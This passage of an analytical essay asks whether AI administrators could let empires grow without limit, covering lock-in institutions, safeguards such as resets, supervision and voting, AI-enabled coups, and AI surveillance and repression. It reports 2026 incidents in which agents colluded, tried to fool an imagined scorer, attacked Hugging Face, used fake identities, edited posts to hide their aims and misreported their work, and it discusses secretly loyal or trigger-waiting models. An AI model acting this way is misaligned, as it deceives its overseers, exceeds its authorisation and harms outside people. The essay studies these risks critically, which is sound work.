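The argument can hold even if loyal administrators would remove only part of the control loss. In the example based on Williamson's model, halving the loss at each link was enough to remove the limit on size in practice. If differing aims caused half of that loss, loyal administrators would remove the limit even if messages became no clearer. A state would then grow until something else stopped it, such as the expense of moving troops or fighting a strong neighbour.

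Shah's other objection concerns the kind of AI that people will build. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that advanced AI might consist of many separate services, each optimised for one task. Shah thought such services would probably have agency problems with one another. For example, a service optimised to raise tax revenue might gain by overstating the harvest to one that plans famine relief. Dai agreed, and saw this as a reason to expect competition to replace collections of services with a single general AI, which would not have these problems. Shah replied that people expect services mostly because they seem technically easier to build, and that Dai's point does not affect this argument.

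That question is still open. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that AI will almost certainly not become a single vast mind that absorbs all thinking, and compares AI's development with earlier major transitions in evolution. Shulman uses one such transition, the evolution of multicellular life, as a parallel for his superorganisms, so the comparison does not settle whether the parts would stay loyal.

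### Why rivals might copy the arrangement

Governments might decline to let one AI run a whole country, even if it could do so efficiently. Dai argues that those that declined would fall behind. Shulman had earlier made a similar argument for a world of faster growth, in which emulations might let an economy double in size every few weeks. If one country allowed superorganisms and the others banned them, a major advantage in productivity or growth could quickly give it most of the world's economic and military power. The others could drop their bans or risk having the leading country disarm them.

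Shulman adds that superorganisms might be more willing to fight. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy an enemy completely, but the enemy's retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Self-interested people would each face a 90 percent chance of death, but a superorganism would lose copies that it could replace as soon as it had built new hardware.

Shah questioned whether countries compete as firms do, since inefficient firms go bankrupt but inefficient countries usually survive. Unless war eliminates the inefficient countries, Dai's outcome requires governments to think through the long-term effects of AI, notice this argument and trust it enough to act on it. Dai admitted oversimplifying and pointed to more ordinary pressures. Leaders and voters want power and prestige, and some countries are already authoritarian and would centralise anyway. Dai also recalled that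 many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs, but acknowledged that the example is a reason to be wary of using theory to predict the future. Both agreed that direct military competition would push countries towards the arrangement.

Shah and Dai disagreed about how much domestic politics could resist the concentration of power. Shah thought that the institutions that stop companies from gaining too much power would continue to do so, and that the danger was a government escaping its voters' control. Dai first attributed those institutions mainly to competition between countries, which would start to favour concentration, and then accepted that people's fear of concentrated power would also persist. But Dai thought that countries that successfully resisted and grew more slowly as a result would have little influence on the long-term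 future.

Shulman also describes a way for states to combine without conquest. Two states that distrust each other could form joint inspection teams made of copies from both sides. The teams would run inside a program whose code both states could read, send only short public messages, and be reset regularly to a saved version, so that neither side could use them as spies. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently. He thinks such arrangements could produce a single world authority if extended to enough states. They could equally let states keep a treaty and remain separate, since the inspectors would remove much of the mistrust that makes disarmament hard.

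### Why past governments did not last

A state that grew by absorbing its neighbours would also have to hold together. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue fixed aims for millions of years. They leave aside how likely anyone is to build one, and they assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. They go through four overlapping reasons why governments have fallen to show that history does not rule out such institutions.

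Invasion is the most obvious foreign threat to a government. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies destroyed it. Foreign countries can also weaken a government by example. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Communist officials in the Soviet Union lost faith in their system when they saw richer and happier people abroad. AI officials might not lose faith in this way, but they would not stop an invading army by themselves. A world government would have no foreign enemies, which helps explain how it could last, but an empire that is still expanding would need some other protection.

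The second cause is ageing and death, which bring in new leaders with different views. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues cite a then-unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years, presumably because most lose power in other ways first. Both could be right, because a party can change its ideology at each succession even if few of its leaders die of old age.

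AI administrators would not age, and copies in many places would protect them from accidents and assassins. But a human ruler above them would still die, and his loyal administrators would then need to know whom to obey. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the institution's aims in one or more minds, either emulated people or AIs that have studied what the founders wanted. These minds could rule on new cases, which would solve the succession problem by leaving the founders, or a model of them, in charge.

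New technology has also unsettled governments by favouring new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and made hierarchy more acceptable, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such shifts matter when rival groups are fairly evenly matched. In their view, a coalition that already dominated the world, with as many loyal agents as it wanted, would be very unlikely to lose to a previously powerless group because of one invention.

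They divide the last cause, revolt, into two kinds. In one, the army or security forces rebel or stand aside, as Rome's armies did in the third century. Loyal AI soldiers and officials would rule this out. In the other, a revolt succeeds even though the government's forces fight it. Preventing this depends on how much stronger the government is than its people.

Finnveden and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to administering the whole world, since China's government already administers nearly a fifth of the world's people. China is an imperfect precedent, because the Qing governed an even larger share, partly by asking very little of their subjects.

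### Error correction, resets and votes

An institution that has to keep the same aims for centuries must first store them without error. A simple method is to keep several copies and go by the majority. If each of three copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage at a given point, the majority will be wrong there about 3 times in a million. With five copies, that falls to about once in 100 million. Computers can protect calculations similarly, by doing each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. Finnveden and colleagues note that the extra hardware this needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles it. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a fire could destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would also keep copies far apart.

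Error correction preserves data, but an AI administrator also has to learn, and perfectly correct processing of new information could still change its aims. In people, values seem to be mixed up with habits and ways of thinking. If the same is true of AI, learning about a province could alter what the governor is trying to do, as Hanson feared. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody can rule this out, and propose several safeguards:

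- The institution resets an AI to a well-tested state whenever its task does not require long experience.
- Where experience matters, AIs that have learned less supervise the experienced one and test it repeatedly. They may not understand all its decisions, but they can block catastrophic ones.
- For important decisions, the institution starts several copies of the original AI, tells each of them about the case in a different way, and lets them discuss it or vote.

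The second safeguard largely answers Hanson's objection about lost knowledge, but it brings back some agency costs, because governors who keep their experience need supervision and spending on supervision is an agency cost. This cost should still be lower than with human inspectors, because the supervisors have no reason to take bribes. It would also grow in proportion to the number of governors, unless checking the governors' work against one another's became harder as the empire grew.

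Having several copies of an AI vote on each decision protects against random drift. If each of five copies has a 10 percent chance of judging wrongly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong a little under 1 percent of the time. With eleven copies the figure is about 0.03 percent. But if one persuasive argument would mislead every copy, they will all vote the wrong way. To catch such cases, Finnveden and colleagues suggest varying the order in which copies hear the evidence and asking less-informed copies whether they would accept the result. As a last resort, the institution could refuse to consider troublesome ideas at all, or halt technological and social change to prevent new cases from arising. A state that did this might keep its aims but lose its ability to deal with anything unexpected.

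Testing could also miss an AI that behaves well in every situation the testers can create but badly in one they cannot fake, such as a very long sequence of events or the solution to a mathematical problem that is easy to check but too hard for the testers to solve. An AI planning to rebel could wait for such a signal. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising the AI whenever one appears, and also trying to read its aims directly from its internal computations. They think it more likely than not that this kind of reading will become possible for an institution prepared to pay for it. They add that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would be seriously wrong if done to human minds, and might also be wrong for AI systems if those systems have interests.

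All these methods depend on an AI that already pursues the right aims. Finnveden and colleagues wrote that people knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about doing the same with humans. They still expected this problem to be solved, because the institution could use AI of only human ability and test it for as long as it liked, even if this made its systems slow and expensive. It could accept these drawbacks because it would already dominate the world and could forbid faster, less reliable systems.

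Rival states would not have that freedom, because the competition that Dai expects to spread AI government would also reward whoever tested less and deployed sooner. Shulman warned in 2010 that intense competition could force emulations to adopt changes that raised productivity at the risk of insanity or altered values. A government could therefore face the most pressure to hand its provinces to AI administrators before it had good reason to trust them.

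## Whom AI agents obey, and how reliably

The case for AI administrators assumes that they would pursue the ruler's aims and stay within his orders. No AI has yet governed a province, but AI agents already work for days at a time with little supervision, mainly on software and computer security. In the summer of 2026 some of them went far beyond their tasks. The detailed accounts that investigators published are the closest evidence so far of how loyal AI administrators would be.

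### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on their skill at attacking software. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof, but some of the problems were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what many of the agents did when given impossible problems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the AI-testing organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

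OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a place where they could leave messages for each other. Between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the code for any problem without solving it. They expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and reject codes obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to fool it, although OpenAI had not installed any such check.

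About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. They copied private material before the company shut them out on 13 July.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data because it considered this manipulation. But these objections rarely stopped anything. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

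No agent alerted a human, and investigators who searched the records found only three to six that considered doing so. Some of these reasoned that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. A reporting channel, like the Kangxi emperor's palace memorials, might have helped the second group. *AGI and Lock-in* includes AI systems supervising each other among its safeguards, but here hundreds of agents watched their peers break the rules without telling anyone outside.

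They were loyal to one another, though. Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some that were nearly out of time volunteered for experiments that would ruin their own chance of passing. This came close to the behavior Shulman had imagined, in which copies would accept deletion for the sake of the group. The agents had what Ibn Khaldun called asabiyya, or group solidarity, but it bound them to each other and to passing the test, which was not what OpenAI wanted. Shared aims among copies therefore help a ruler only if he has the same aims.

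The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched, and many of them faced problems that nobody could solve honestly. The incident therefore doesn't show how often an agent with a reasonable task would misbehave.

### AISI's 122 runs

On 28 July the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* traces this to one computer-security exercise, which AISI had run 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

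In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a program that the public uses. It pressed the program's maintainer to accept the code, using several invented identities. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took no such actions in 44 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so the difference between the models is less certain than it appears from the totals.

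AISI had made misbehaviour easier by giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' filters against misuse. Mistakes in some of the instructions led agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in runs without these mistakes. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it does not yet know when they understood that the people were real.

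A clear prohibition might not have been enough. AISI also tested another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation before its release in September. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes attacked simulated targets even though its instructions ruled out anything not on a list. In some cases it reasoned that an action was not allowed but took it anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

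GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 percent of these runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set. The figures count completed attacks, so some of the increase may come from greater skill rather than a greater tendency to attempt attacks. The model may also have suspected that the targets were not real, and AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards.

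### Whether the failures can be reduced

OpenAI reports a more favourable result from its own tests. According to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the model respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be true because the two organisations tested different situations. A ruler choosing administrators would need to know which tests resembled governing a province.

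The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse by OpenAI's own standards, and in September the company shelved its planned October release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. The ruler's losses in the story of the governor and the hail also began with misreporting and unauthorised action.

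Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. This is a new form of the governor's dilemma. Egorov and Sonin's dictator avoided able ministers because such ministers could judge which plots would succeed. With AI agents, the persistence that gets a difficult job done can also lead them to violate a prohibition.

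OpenAI found the fault before release and plans to investigate the cause. A ruler could likewise keep using an older, well-tested version until a new one passed its tests. Several of the conditions behind the summer's incidents also look fixable, since developers can check that tasks are possible, state the limits clearly, restrict internet access and provide a way to report wrongdoing. AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

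Monitoring is an agency cost, however. Wijk and colleagues estimate that in July they used about $400,000 worth of computing, or roughly $300 for each record they examined. OpenAI provided the computing free. Monitoring may also become less effective. Investigators rely heavily on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a model can score better on alignment tests while becoming harder to monitor in this way.

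### A hundred governors with one flaw

Suppose an empire has a hundred provinces, and each governor has a 1 percent chance of rebelling in any year. If the governors are different people who decide independently, the ruler should expect about one revolt a year. The chance that ten or more rebel in the same year is less than 1 in 10 million. The ruler can usually put down a single revolt, because the ninety-nine loyal provinces can send troops against the rebel.

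If the governors are instead copies of one AI, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that something triggers a flaw they all share, there is still an average of one revolt a year. But all hundred provinces rebel together, about once a century, and the ruler then has no one left to send against them. The empire has only an even chance of lasting 69 years. Arbesman found that ancient empires lasted 220 years on average. To match that, even with no other risks, the chance of triggering the flaw would have to be below half a percent a year.

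The ruler would find this danger hard to notice. Even with the flaw, he would have an 82 percent chance of seeing no revolt in his first twenty years, whereas with independent human governors he would almost certainly have seen several. Testing would require a thousand different staged temptations, because copies tend to respond to the same situation in the same way, and running a thousand of them through the same temptation would teach him little more than running a few.

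Buying models from two suppliers would reduce the risk of losing the whole empire. If the two suppliers' models fail independently and each governs fifty provinces, the chance of losing everything in a given year falls from 1 percent to 1 in 10,000. The chance of losing half the empire is about 2 percent, but the loyal half could fight back.

The July incident casts some doubt on whether failures would stay independent. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in once one of them had found a way to do it. These agents were already cheating together, so the figure is weak evidence about agents in general. An unreleased OpenAI model did most of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, according to Greenblatt's short summary of the investigation (2026), which has the same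 title. The two models may have shared flaws from their training, since both came from one company, but they could also read each other's messages. At AISI, too, an agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. A ruler who wanted independent administrators would have to keep them from conspiring, which OpenAI had tried to do.

### Whose agents they would be

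If developers removed all these faults, AI agents would do exactly what their principal wanted, so their actions would depend on who the principal was. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state. It relies on reasoning and scenarios, since no such coup has happened, and it concerns AI far more capable than any that existed when it was published.

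One danger is singular loyalty, where AI systems openly obey one person ahead of the law or the institution they work for. Today even a dictator needs officials and soldiers willing to carry out his orders, and AI systems could replace them. Leaders might obtain such loyalty without planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government rushes military robots into service during a crisis, and their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first.

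The ruler in the argument about empires wants singular loyalty, which would solve his problem with governors but also make his promises harder to believe. In Myerson's model, captains trust a leader only if they can remove him together when he cheats one of them. Forethought notes that a ruler with loyal AI systems could replace even his closest allies. Allies who foresaw this would have good reason to turn against him before the systems were ready, or to protect themselves by keeping some hidden control over the systems.

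Forethought calls this kind of hidden control secret loyalty. The AI appears to serve the institution but works for someone else. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to detect in 2025, but expects detection to become much harder. The head of an AI company might first replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on, until systems secretly loyal to him were running ministries and armies.

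The third danger is exclusive access, where a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's for tasks such as planning, hacking and weapons design. Forethought expects rising costs to leave fewer companies at the frontier, and executives to keep the strongest systems for themselves, citing security. These advantages reinforce each other, since someone with the best AI could insert a secret loyalty that nobody else's AI could find.

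An emperor who replaced his governors with AI would therefore have to watch the people who build, update and repair it. Myerson's condition for loyalty shows how much their loyalty might cost. In the earlier example, a distant governor's loyalty cost 4,000 sacks of grain, so the loyalty of a hundred such governors would cost 400,000. A builder with secret control of all hundred AI governors could take the whole empire, worth perhaps a million sacks. If he had the same 40 percent chance of success as a distant governor, his loyalty would also cost 400,000 sacks, and the emperor would have saved nothing. It would cost 50,000 if audits cut his chance to 5 percent, and 900,000 if no audit could find the AI's secret loyalty to him and his chance were 90 percent.

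A secret loyalty is also harder to insert when more builders must cooperate. If it takes ten engineers, and each independently has an even chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is about 1 in 1,000. If AI systems do the engineering, one person may be able to insert it alone. Forethought recommends audits of models and their training data, several independent suppliers for military systems, and a rule that no single person may direct enough of those systems to stage a coup. A ruler who fears his builders would welcome the audits but would probably resist any rule that also bound him.

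Auditors would depend on the builders for access, which would put them in a weak position even if nobody bribed them. OpenAI cooperated well with Wijk and colleagues, giving them records they asked for and inviting them back twice. But OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report, and the investigators could not query the model that had done most of the damage. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, though that model had taken part in the attack. They stand by their conclusions, but say that some of their drafting and editing decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators.

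These costs would probably not limit an empire's size. What a ruler must pay to keep the builder loyal rises in proportion to the number of provinces, so each new province would still be worth taking. But the costs would change how empires end. When Postumus broke away from Rome, Aurelian could eventually recover Gaul because he still had an army elsewhere, whereas a ruler whose AI governors all secretly obeyed someone else would lose everything at once.

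### Rulers who sign what others draft

An administrator can also take power from a ruler without rebelling. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that Chinese emperors often kept the right to decide while their ministers gained the practical capacity to govern. Niu attributes this to a "verification gap", in which emperors could not check what their ministers told them, so ministers who controlled the information also controlled the decisions.

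Niu takes one example from each of three dynasties. Under the Qin, the chief minister Zhao Gao presented the emperor with a deer and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, after which the court was terrified of contradicting him. Under the Tang, eunuchs who carried urgent messages came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. The founder of the Ming abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep all power for himself, which left him and his successors with more paperwork than one man could handle. Secretaries began attaching a draft reply to each report. The emperor could approve a draft with a stroke of red ink, but if he rejected it he had to work out an answer himself.

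Niu finds a modern counterpart for each. Developers train AI models on human approval, so the models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. Search systems determine which documents an official sees, and language models write the drafts that officials sign. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. Officials kept the right to review each file, but in practice families could rarely get the label removed.

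The history supports the theory unevenly. Zhao Gao silenced the court through fear of punishment, which an AI model trained to please its user does not need. The Tang eunuchs also commanded the palace army, which better explains how they could choose emperors. The Ming secretaries are the best match, since they had neither soldiers nor the power to issue orders of their own. But they still needed the emperor's approval. When the Wanli emperor (reigned 1572–1620) spent years refusing to answer many of the reports he received or to fill vacant posts, his secretaries could not govern without him.

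Niu's statistical test is weak. It covers ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, with 80 observations. A rise of 0.1 in a country's score for online government services, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the probability that a public database of AI failures recorded any incident there the following year. The result is significant only at the 10 percent level, and a second version that reaches the 5 percent level rests on six countries. The score measures how many services are online, not how far officials rely on AI. Niu suggests that capable administrations deal with failures internally, out of public view, but concedes that the data cannot rule out that such states are simply safer.

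According to the theory, even if AI administrators never rebelled, a ruler could still need a way to know that they were competent and shared his goals. If both were true, he would lose nothing by signing their drafts. Niu proposes deliberately slowing the process down so that someone can check how the AI reached its advice.

Random checks are better at catching frequent slanting than rare slanting. Suppose AI administrators draft 1,000 decisions a day, and each day the ruler picks ten at random and has someone check them against the original records. If the AI slants one draft in a hundred, he has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one within a month. If it slants only one decision a year, he has a 1 percent chance of catching it, and that decision could do serious harm if it settles who controls the next version of the software.

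## Automated policing and armed force

Honest AI administrators would not be enough to hold an empire together, because its subjects could still refuse to pay taxes, riot or try to secede. Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch their subjects and force them to obey. In the twentieth century, resistance from subjects seems to have limited empires more than disloyal governors did. The argument that AI would remove the limits on the size of empires therefore also depends on machines that can do the work of police and soldiers.

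Suppose a province of 100,000 people pays 20,000 sacks of grain a year in tax, and each policeman or soldier costs 10 sacks a year. If most people accept the ruler, he might need one enforcer for every 200 of them. These 500 enforcers would cost 5,000 sacks and leave him 15,000. If most people hate him, he might need one for every 40. These 2,500 enforcers would cost 25,000 sacks, 5,000 more than the province pays. Machines that halved the cost of enforcement would turn that loss into a gain of 7,500 sacks.

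The number of enforcers in this example depends on how people feel about the ruler, not on how many provinces he has. So enforcement is not in itself an administrative diseconomy of scale. It limits an empire's size when expansion brings in people more hostile than those the ruler already governs, as conquest often does.

### How many enforcers a state needs

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, watched the country's people unusually closely. It had 91,000 full-time officers, about 0.6 percent of the population, according to The Diplomat (2024). China would need 8.4 million secret police to match that ratio. It has about 100,000, along with about 2 million uniformed police.

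The Stasi also had about 190,000 informants by 1989. The political scientist Minxin Pei estimates that China has as many as 15 million (interview in Cheung 2024, *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*).

| | East Germany, 1989 | China, about 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 16.4 million | 1.4 billion |
| People per secret police officer | 180 | 14,000 |
| People per informant | 86 | 93 |

Relative to population, China has far fewer secret police than East Germany had, but about as many informants. The comparison is rough, because most Chinese informants do not spy on dissidents. Pei says that only about 3 percent of what the largest group of informants reports concerns people the Party regards as enemies, and the rest describes what is going on in society. China also pays an attendant for each "grid" of about 1,000 people to patrol it and report problems by smartphone. Covering the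 whole country would take about 1.4 million attendants.

### Soldiers who would not shoot

On 11 March 1917, soldiers in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, fired on crowds protesting about food shortages and the war. The next morning men of the Volynsky regiment, which had done some of the shooting, killed their captain and persuaded neighbouring regiments to join them. No ambitious general led the mutiny, but by nightfall the government had hardly any obedient troops left in the city, and Tsar Nicholas II abdicated on 15 March.

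A soldier who refuses an order alone can expect a court martial, but if his whole regiment refuses, nobody is left to arrest him. Refusal can therefore spread quickly once soldiers expect others to join. It can also fail, as it did in May 1989, when the general commanding China's 38th Army refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters. The Party removed and later imprisoned him, and other commanders obeyed.

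East Germany's leaders had less success later in 1989, because too few people were willing to order violence or carry it out. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition groups through its informants, and it knew that protesters marched through Leipzig every Monday. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched, while roughly 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen stood ready. The leaders sent no clear order, local commanders did not want a massacre, and some militiamen had not reported for duty. The police stood back, the marches grew, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

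Watching, deciding and coercing are separate jobs, and AI could make some of them much cheaper than others.

### Watching

China's Ministry of Public Security started a digital surveillance system called the Golden Shield Project in 1998. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu 2020) describes how it works against petitioners, people who travel to a higher authority to complain about local officials. When a petitioner on the police blacklist books a ticket to the provincial capital or to Beijing, the system notifies the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. The software replaces someone watching the station, but officers still have to turn the petitioner back.

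In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial-recognition software reduces unrest. They combined reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with police contracts for the software. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because purchases followed unrest, simply comparing unrest in prefectures with more and less software would be misleading.

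To get round this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. Certain conditions made unrest more likely on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China, but the same weather increased unrest less where police had already bought more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras without AI made no detectable difference. Nor did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals, schools and public banks, so the reduction probably did not come from local governments being richer or better run.

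The estimate of a quarter is not very precise, and in two of the four versions of the test it is significant only at the 10 percent level. Police departments also hired fewer people a year after buying the software, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs rather than patrol jobs.

Pei puts much less weight on the technology. In *The Sentinel State* (2023), he argues that China's surveillance system is above all labour-intensive. He told Cheung that a mask or a hat can make a face hard to recognise and that aluminium foil stops the police tracking a phone. China Leadership Monitor reports that some protesters wore masks and hoods during the November 2022 demonstrations against Covid lockdowns, and concludes that only manpower can fill such gaps. Cameras also need constant cleaning because China is dusty, and local governments have to keep paying for upgrades. Pei therefore thinks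 high technology costs governments money instead of saving it. WBUR (2024) reports that China's domestic security spending rose twenty-fourfold between 1991 and 2020, though the economy also grew enormously.

Pei's account and the weather study are compatible. Beraja and colleagues measured how much additional AI reduces unrest, and they say their results do not show that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Pei describes who does most of the surveillance work, and he accepts that technology makes the Chinese system more powerful than the Stasi was, since police in Shanghai know a traveller from Beijing has arrived as soon as he switches on his phone.

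Informants also do things that a face-recognition camera cannot. In a gazette from Shaanxi province, Pei found a breakdown of police spies by task. About 10 percent infiltrated suspected gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, about 40 percent watched places such as railway stations and libraries, and the other half told their handlers what they heard. Cameras could replace many of the people who watch stations. Language models, which were much weaker in the years Pei mainly studied, could replace some of those who pass on conversations.

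Suppose each of 1.4 billion people writes 5,000 words of messages a day, and software can read a million words for 10 cents. Reading everything would cost $700,000 a day, or about 18 cents per person per year, which is less than any state could pay an informant. The software would miss speech out of range of a microphone, and people who knew about it would write less honestly. Xu points out that citizens of dictatorships already hide their opinions when they fear punishment. Even so, surveillance is the job whose cost per subject has fallen most clearly.

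### Deciding whom to arrest

Xu argues that dictators often cannot tell the committed opponents who organise protests from people who are merely discontented, so they spend money on everyone. Better surveillance lets them arrest the organisers and spend less on the rest.

In an invented example, a town of 10,000 people contains 50 organisers. Welfare of one sack of grain per person, or 10,000 sacks in total, would keep the discontented at home. Each arrest costs 40 sacks. If the police know who the organisers are, they make 50 arrests, which cost 2,000 sacks. If they have to arrest 20 people to catch each organiser, they make 1,000 arrests, which cost 40,000 sacks, four times the cost of welfare. The ruler switches from welfare to arrests once the police need fewer than five arrests to catch an organiser.

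Xu tested this on about 2,860 Chinese counties by comparing changes in those that had completed a stage of the Golden Shield with changes over the same years in those that had not. After the first stage, which built population databases and identity tracking, counties with the system spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts. The second stage, which added street cameras, raised the number of recorded political prisoners by about 0.1 per county per year, compared with an average of 0.13. Spending on welfare and farming rose less in counties with the first stage, and the shortfall was about 60 percent larger than the extra spending on security.

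These counties therefore spent more on police but less in total on keeping people quiet, as the theory predicts. This saving excludes most of the cost of the surveillance system, which the central government paid. The count of prisoners, 4,531 detentions in twelve years, is also small and surely incomplete. By 2017 the difference between counties with and without the cameras had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide.

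Finding new opponents is harder than following known ones, and Pei says that the Chinese system cannot foresee threats it does not already know about. Suppose one person in 10,000 will organise a protest next year, and software classifies 99 percent of people correctly. In a province of 10 million, it would flag 990 of the 1,000 future organisers, along with about 100,000 people who would have done nothing. The police could not question them all, and arresting them all would make new enemies. AI agents could investigate each of them at little cost, which would also reduce the cost of decisions per subject. But the remaining mistakes would still fall on people who had been loyal or indifferent.

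Automated decisions could also be faster. According to Pei, the protests of November 2022 surprised Beijing partly because they happened on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty. Officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions, and the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, did not meet that day. Pei thinks copycat protests follow if a government does not crack down within 24 hours. Software would run at all hours, but the Party did not let local officials act alone, and it might be equally reluctant to let software do so.

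### Force without soldiers

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that autocracies need people to carry out their orders, that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be," and that AI would remove this limit. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled by a powerful AI and all coordinated by an even more powerful one. They might defeat any army in the world and suppress dissent by following every citizen. Unlike the soldiers in Petrograd, such drones would have had no reason to stop firing on the second day.

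Amodei worries about democracies too, because a government that needs only a few people to operate its forces could evade the safeguards that normally stop it from turning them on its own people. The Decoder reports that his main concern about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". His claim is a prediction about machines that nobody has built yet. The Decoder also mentions critics who accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition.

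Hadshar writes in *Extreme power concentration* that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading other forces not to intervene, whereas someone who controlled enough military AI systems would have to persuade only the people who build and maintain them, a much smaller group than an army.

Present weapons are a long way from this. Amodei notes that drone warfare in Ukraine is not yet fully autonomous. Soldiers still launch, supply and repair the drones, and a person usually steers the drone or chooses its target. A crew can therefore still stop an attack by refusing to fly, although a pilot some kilometres away may find it easier to kill than a soldier facing a crowd.

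Killing is also a small part of ruling. A drone can follow a person or kill him, but it cannot search a barn for hidden grain, bring a suspect to court or run a prison. These jobs require people on the ground, or robots that can move through buildings and restrain someone who struggles. A ruler who depends on taxes also wants his subjects alive and at work. Hadshar warns that this restraint would weaken if AI did most of the work and AI companies supplied most of the revenue, because a government would then have less reason to care whether its people were healthy and content.

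Even following everyone would be expensive for a ruler. Suppose a small drone costs $1,000, flies for half an hour and takes an hour to recharge. Following one person day and night then takes three drones. Pei estimates that the Chinese blacklist contains about 1 percent of the population, or 14 million people. Following them would take 42 million drones, costing $42 billion. Following all 1.4 billion people would take 4.2 billion drones, costing $4.2 trillion before any repairs. Such a force is practical only if the ruler already knows from surveillance whom to follow.

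Drones could make it much cheaper to threaten each subject with death once they need fewer crews, but the cost of arresting, guarding and taxing people has hardly fallen, except for the desk work.

### Tools for those who resist

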